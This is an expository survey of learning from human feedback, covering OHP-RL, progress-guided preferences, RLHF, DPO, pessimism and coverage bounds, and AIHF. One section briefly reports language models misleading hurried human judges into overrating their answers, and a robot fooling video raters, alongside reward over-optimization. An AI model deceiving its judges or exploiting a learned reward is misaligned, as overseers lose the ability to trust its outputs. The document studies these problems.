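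In a driving simulator with a human supervisor, the method succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, with the person in control for 2,900 of them. The next best method reached 46%, and the person 95%. Cloning never succeeded, even with 20,000 steps of human driving. With a simulated expert, the full method reached 81%, copying alone 42% and comparisons alone 4%, so the comparisons worked only in combination with copying. All the tests were in simulation, and the method assumes that the person always knows the best correction.

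*OHP-RL* applies the idea to a real robot arm, which also receives a reward of 1 whenever an image classifier detects success. A learned weight between 0 and 1 controls how strongly each takeover affects the policy. The weight falls once the robot's action looks as good as the person's, so the robot can eventually improve on the person's corrections.

After training with OHP-RL, the robot pressed a bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. A version of DAgger that only imitated the takeovers reached 64%, 26% and 12%. Another method, which copies the takeovers and also learns from the reward, did almost as well as OHP-RL on the sandbag, at 66%. But when the person only moved the arm to safety instead of toward the goal, that method fell to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%. Learning from comparisons seems to require less precise help than copying does.

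The paper proves no guarantee, and its robot learns from a known success reward. Without reinforcement learning on that reward, OHP-RL pressed the bell on only 34% of attempts.

### Turning progress into comparisons

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, generate comparisons without a person to label them. Their method collects runs from a partly trained robot and measures how far each has advanced through the stages of a demonstration, in the right order. It scores each segment of a run by the progress made during that segment, so a segment near the end gets no credit for earlier work. Since a task may have several good solutions, the method scores each segment against several demonstrations and keeps the highest score. When two segments have clearly different scores, it labels the higher-scoring one as better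 and trains the policy on that comparison.

These labels are based on the assumption that advancing as the expert did is better, so they add no new judgment of what is good. They do apply that assumption to the robot's own runs, which cloning would either ignore or copy along with their mistakes.

On five simulated manipulation tasks, the method raised policies' success rates from about 40% to between 56% and 97%. Luu and colleagues also applied it to GR00T N1.7, a robot model with 3 billion parameters, using five demonstrations and 20 of the model's own runs for each of ten household tasks. The average success rate rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Cloning the demonstrations and the successful runs reached 64.8%, even though it used extra information about which runs had succeeded.

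The gains depended on having some useful runs to compare. On one task, placing two moka pots on a stove, none of the model's 20 runs had succeeded, and the trained policy succeeded only 1.3% of the time. Luu and colleagues give no guarantee relative to the expert, and they note that the progress score may be wrong on tasks where the robot has to undo a step before continuing.

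## What does training on preferences alone guarantee by comparison?

Training on preferences uses a judge who compares behaviors instead of an expert who demonstrates the task. If the learner is cautious about what the comparisons leave uncertain, it can do nearly as well as any policy whose behavior the comparisons cover well. This guarantee doesn't require an expert, so it can apply to tasks that people can judge but not perform.

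### From comparisons to a policy

For language models, the usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe its steps:

1. Train a pretrained model on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. Ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model r that makes their choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
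3. Use reinforcement learning to raise this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

Standard RLHF therefore starts from demonstrations, although its later steps use only comparisons. Step 3 looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models, which is zero when they are identical. The best policy has a simple form:

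π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equally often, and the first has a reward higher by 1. The best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the probabilities that π and π_ref give those answers. DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It needs less memory than RLHF and doesn't generate new answers during training.

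### Why the best-fitting reward can fail

Suppose a model can give answer A, B or C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Judges have compared A with B 10,000 times, but C with B only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If C wins, its best-fitting reward is the highest value allowed, so a learner that maximizes the fitted reward chooses C and gets a true reward 2 lower than A's. More comparisons of A with B don't reduce this risk.

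Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem with four actions where maximizing the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Their remedy is *pessimism*, in which the learner keeps every reward that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the reward under which it does worst. One lucky win is weak evidence about C, so C's worst plausible reward is low, and the learner chooses A.

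A pessimistic learner doesn't need good data on the best policy. Suppose the best answer is worth 1.0 but judges have hardly seen it, while the estimate for another answer, worth 0.9, is off by at most 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from that estimate gives a lower limit of at least 0.8. The learner picks the answer with the highest lower limit, so its choice is worth at least 0.8 if all the limits are valid. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls it a general lesson that the learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well.

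Zhu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, with judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of any chosen comparison policy π by at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (μ(π) − v)‖₂

Here n is the number of comparisons, μ(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, and v is a reference point that the engineer chooses. The matrix Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each feature. If they never differed in politeness, the weight on politeness can't be estimated from the data, and the bound is useless for a policy that is more polite than v. The constant also grows exponentially with the size of the possible rewards. When one answer is far better, judges almost always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better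 it is.

### Coverage in language models and longer tasks

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, extend this kind of guarantee to general classes of language models. They measure coverage by

C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over π's own answers

where π_ref generated the answers that people compared. C is 1 for π_ref itself. It is 100 for a policy that always gives an answer π_ref gives 1% of the time, and the number of comparisons needed to compete with a policy grows in proportion to C. Without pessimism, the number typically depends on the largest C of any policy in the class.

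Huang and colleagues show that the KL penalty in RLHF, which resembles a form of pessimism, is too weak. If a policy always gives an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance under π_ref, its KL divergence is only 13.8, while its C is a million. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the penalty grows with the probability ratio and not just its logarithm, which is enough to compete with any well-covered policy.

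Zeng and colleagues illustrate a further weakness of DPO with an example of three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. In the only comparison, the first is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability and the first has some, even if most of the probability goes to the third. RLHF never gives the third answer, because the penalty for doing so is infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that DPO can fail when the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers.

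Three recent papers clarify when pessimism is necessary. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that, for one-step problems with a KL penalty, coverage of the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can succeed without pessimism, using on the order of 1/ε comparisons. But *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that such results either require coverage of all policies or include a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.1, that factor could be e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

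In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove a bound of order H²√(C/n) for tasks with H steps when judges compare whole trajectories. C is now the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy does. With ten steps, C = 2 and a maximum total reward of 10, coming within 1 of the optimal policy's reward takes on the order of 20,000 trajectories.

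Ren and Xie also show that learning only from outcomes can be very inefficient. If a task of H steps succeeds only when every step succeeds, a learner that sees only whether each attempt succeeded may need on the order of 2^H attempts, or about a million for 20 steps.

Pessimism is also hard to implement. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that the learner has to know how large its estimation error might be and how well the data cover each candidate policy. Another option is to collect new comparisons as the model improves, but this requires people to keep judging answers throughout training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with this approach, a well-chosen first set of answers can give nearly optimal coverage in all later rounds.

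### A guarantee without an expert

The coverage guarantee can be stronger or weaker than the apprenticeship guarantee, depending on which answers the comparisons cover. The learner can outperform every available expert if they cover excellent answers, but if they cover only poor ones, it may learn only which of those is least bad.

The SFT model links the two guarantees. Its coverage coefficient is 1, so Huang and colleagues' learner is never much worse than the SFT model. If the SFT model is within ε of the expert, the final model is within ε plus a small additional error.

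Zhu and colleagues' method has an even closer connection to apprenticeship learning. The pessimistic learner solves:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all plausible w, of w · (μ(π) − v)

If v is the expert's feature expectations, this is the apprentice's worst-case objective, except that the comparisons have narrowed the reward class. The coverage factor is then zero for the expert's policy, so if that policy is among the candidates, the learner does at least as well as the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. Because Zhu and colleagues have no expert in this setting, they suggest using the most common features in the data as v.

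Comparisons also have practical advantages. A passenger who can't drive can still say which of two trips was better. Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations for language models usually cost more to collect than comparisons.

Comparisons from several people may not fit any single reward. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, each of three people ranks three answers consistently, but two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No reward function can fit these majority preferences, because they form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, covering a single good policy is no longer enough in general. Feature matching doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee applies to every reward in the class. If each person's reward is in the class, the apprentice does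 nearly as well as the expert under each of those rewards.

### Over-optimization of the learned reward

When a reward model is wrong about unfamiliar answers, reinforcement learning tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates, which is called *over-optimization*. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward first rose and then fell as training continued. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in true reward as the model moves away from its starting point, while the learned reward keeps rising.

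Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, examined the reward model's errors directly. They trained models to write positive movie reviews, using 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, with a separate sentiment classifier as the true reward. After RLHF, the learned reward's scores for the model's own reviews matched the classifier's scores poorly.

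Poor coverage can also prevent any improvement. In simulated robot tasks, Li and colleagues gave RLHF comparisons between low- and medium-quality runs. For the hopping robot, the preferred runs averaged a return of 3,025 and the others 2,345, while the demonstrations averaged 3,560. RLHF started from a clone of the demonstrator but failed to improve on it. Comparisons between poor and mediocre runs may not show what makes a good run excellent.

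A learner that only copies demonstrations or matches their features avoids over-optimization because it has no learned reward to maximize. Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations and then maximize it can still over-optimize, as Wiliński and colleagues found when they froze the reward in PARED. Regularly updating the reward limited the damage in PARED, but a fixed set of human comparisons provides no such correction.

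### Judges who see only part of what happened

More comparisons don't help if the judges are mistaken about what they are judging. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

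They propose modeling what the judge believes. Each run has actual features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and the judge forms a belief about them. The run's true value is a weighted sum of its actual features, and the judge's feedback applies the same weights to the features the judge believes it has.

Suppose the judge values grasping at 4 and smooth movement at 1. The hand moves smoothly to a position in front of the ball, and the judge believes it has grasped the ball. The judge gives the run a 5, but it is worth only 1. Ordinary training would assign a value of 5 to hovering in front of the ball. A learner that knows what the judge believed can conclude that grasping and smooth movement are together worth 5.

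One such observation doesn't show how much each feature is worth. If the judge also sees a jerky movement, believes that it ended in a grasp and gives it a 4, the learner can work out both weights. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the judge's beliefs about the available observations span all the feature combinations that can occur.

This requires knowing the judge's features and beliefs, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test this.

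Demonstrations avoid one version of the problem, because an expert who has to lift the ball finds out if the hand missed it. But an apprentice that learns from the same video could still fail. If GAIL's discriminator receives only the camera image, it can't distinguish hovering from grasping either. The opposite problem can also occur, when the expert has information the apprentice lacks, as with the ticket seller who knew about seasonal demand.

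### Comparisons as a form of demonstration

Zeng and colleagues point out that a demonstration and a comparison are both choices. An expert who writes an answer chooses it from all possible answers, while a judge chooses between two.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, turn this into a formal link. They define a policy from the reward, π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x), and clone the answers that judges preferred. Apart from a constant, the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ is

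−r(x, y⁺) + log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y))

Now suppose π_ref gives each of the two compared answers half the time and no others. The loss becomes, again apart from a constant,

−log { exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] }

where y⁻ is the rejected answer. This is exactly the loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. At β = 1, the reinforcement learning step then trains the model to imitate π_r. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF is a form of imitation learning in which the preferred answers are the demonstrations.

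However, the derivation uses a different π_ref for each comparison, whereas real RLHF uses the SFT model throughout. Suppose the SFT model gives three answers equally often, and judges prefer the first to each of the others 80% of the time but are evenly split between the other two. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the first answer makes up 53% of the preferred answers. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward gives that answer 67% of the time at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.5. RLHF therefore favors the first answer more than copying the preferred answers would, which helps if the judges are right and the reward model is accurate.

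### One objective for both kinds of data

If both kinds of data reveal a reward, a learner can fit one reward to both. Li and colleagues call their method *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback* (AIHF). Zeng and colleagues write its objective as follows:

maximize over r: γ · average of log π_r(y | x) over demonstrations + α · average of log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) over comparisons

Here π_r is the best policy for r with the KL penalty, P is the Bradley–Terry probability, and γ and α set the weight on each kind of data. Training alternates between two steps:

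1. Adjust the reward to score demonstrations above the model's own answers, and preferred answers above rejected ones.
2. Train the model on the new reward, with the usual penalty.

This is standard RLHF when γ = 0 and inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations when α = 0. SPIN, the earlier method that treats every expert answer as better than the model's own, is a simplified version of the α = 0 case that trains the policy directly, as DPO does.

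Li and colleagues give an example of how adding demonstrations to comparisons can help. Two answers are equally good, and 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, but the first happens to win six of ten comparisons. At β = 1, RLHF gives the first answer 60% of the time because it applies the noisy reward from the comparisons in full. AIHF pools the demonstrations and comparisons, so it gives the first answer 51% of the time (56/110).

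The example assumes that experts and judges have the same tendencies. Suppose instead that the first answer is better and wins nine of the ten comparisons. RLHF then gives it 90% of the time, but AIHF gives it only 59/110 of the time, or 54%, because the experts' indifference outweighs the judges' preference. An engineer who trusts the judges more would have to increase α.

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on four language models, two of which appear in the table below. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, and measured its average score on six standard tests. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with 10,000 of each, and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

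| Training | 7B model, average test score | 1B model, reward score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.46% | Not listed |
| SPIN | 60.35% | 0.625 |
| Standard RLHF | 61.68% | 0.896 |
| DPO | 63.19% | 0.474 |
| AIHF | 64.75% | 1.190 |

The comparison with RLHF is cleaner for the smaller model, because the larger model's "standard RLHF" row is Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model whose developers trained it with a form of DPO. The AIHF version of the larger model also used DPO, on newly generated answers, instead of the usual reinforcement learning because hardware was limited. Nearly half of its gain over SFT came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score rose from 43.0% to 58.4%. Math improved by less than one point.

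Zeng and colleagues also tested the demonstration-only version on MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10. SFT averaged 5.37. Two rounds of inverse reinforcement learning raised this to 6.60, whereas SPIN reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after two. The reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons scored the better answer higher in 72.6% of test pairs, compared with 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. The improvement came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

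A simpler way to combine the data is to add an SFT term to DPO's loss. This scored 64.29% on the 7B tests, nearly as well as AIHF. However, Huang and colleagues prove that this combination doesn't in general compete with every well-covered policy, unless the policy class has a convexity property that language models lack. For AIHF, Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the training procedure approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective. Their theorem doesn't compare the resulting policy with the expert or any other policy.
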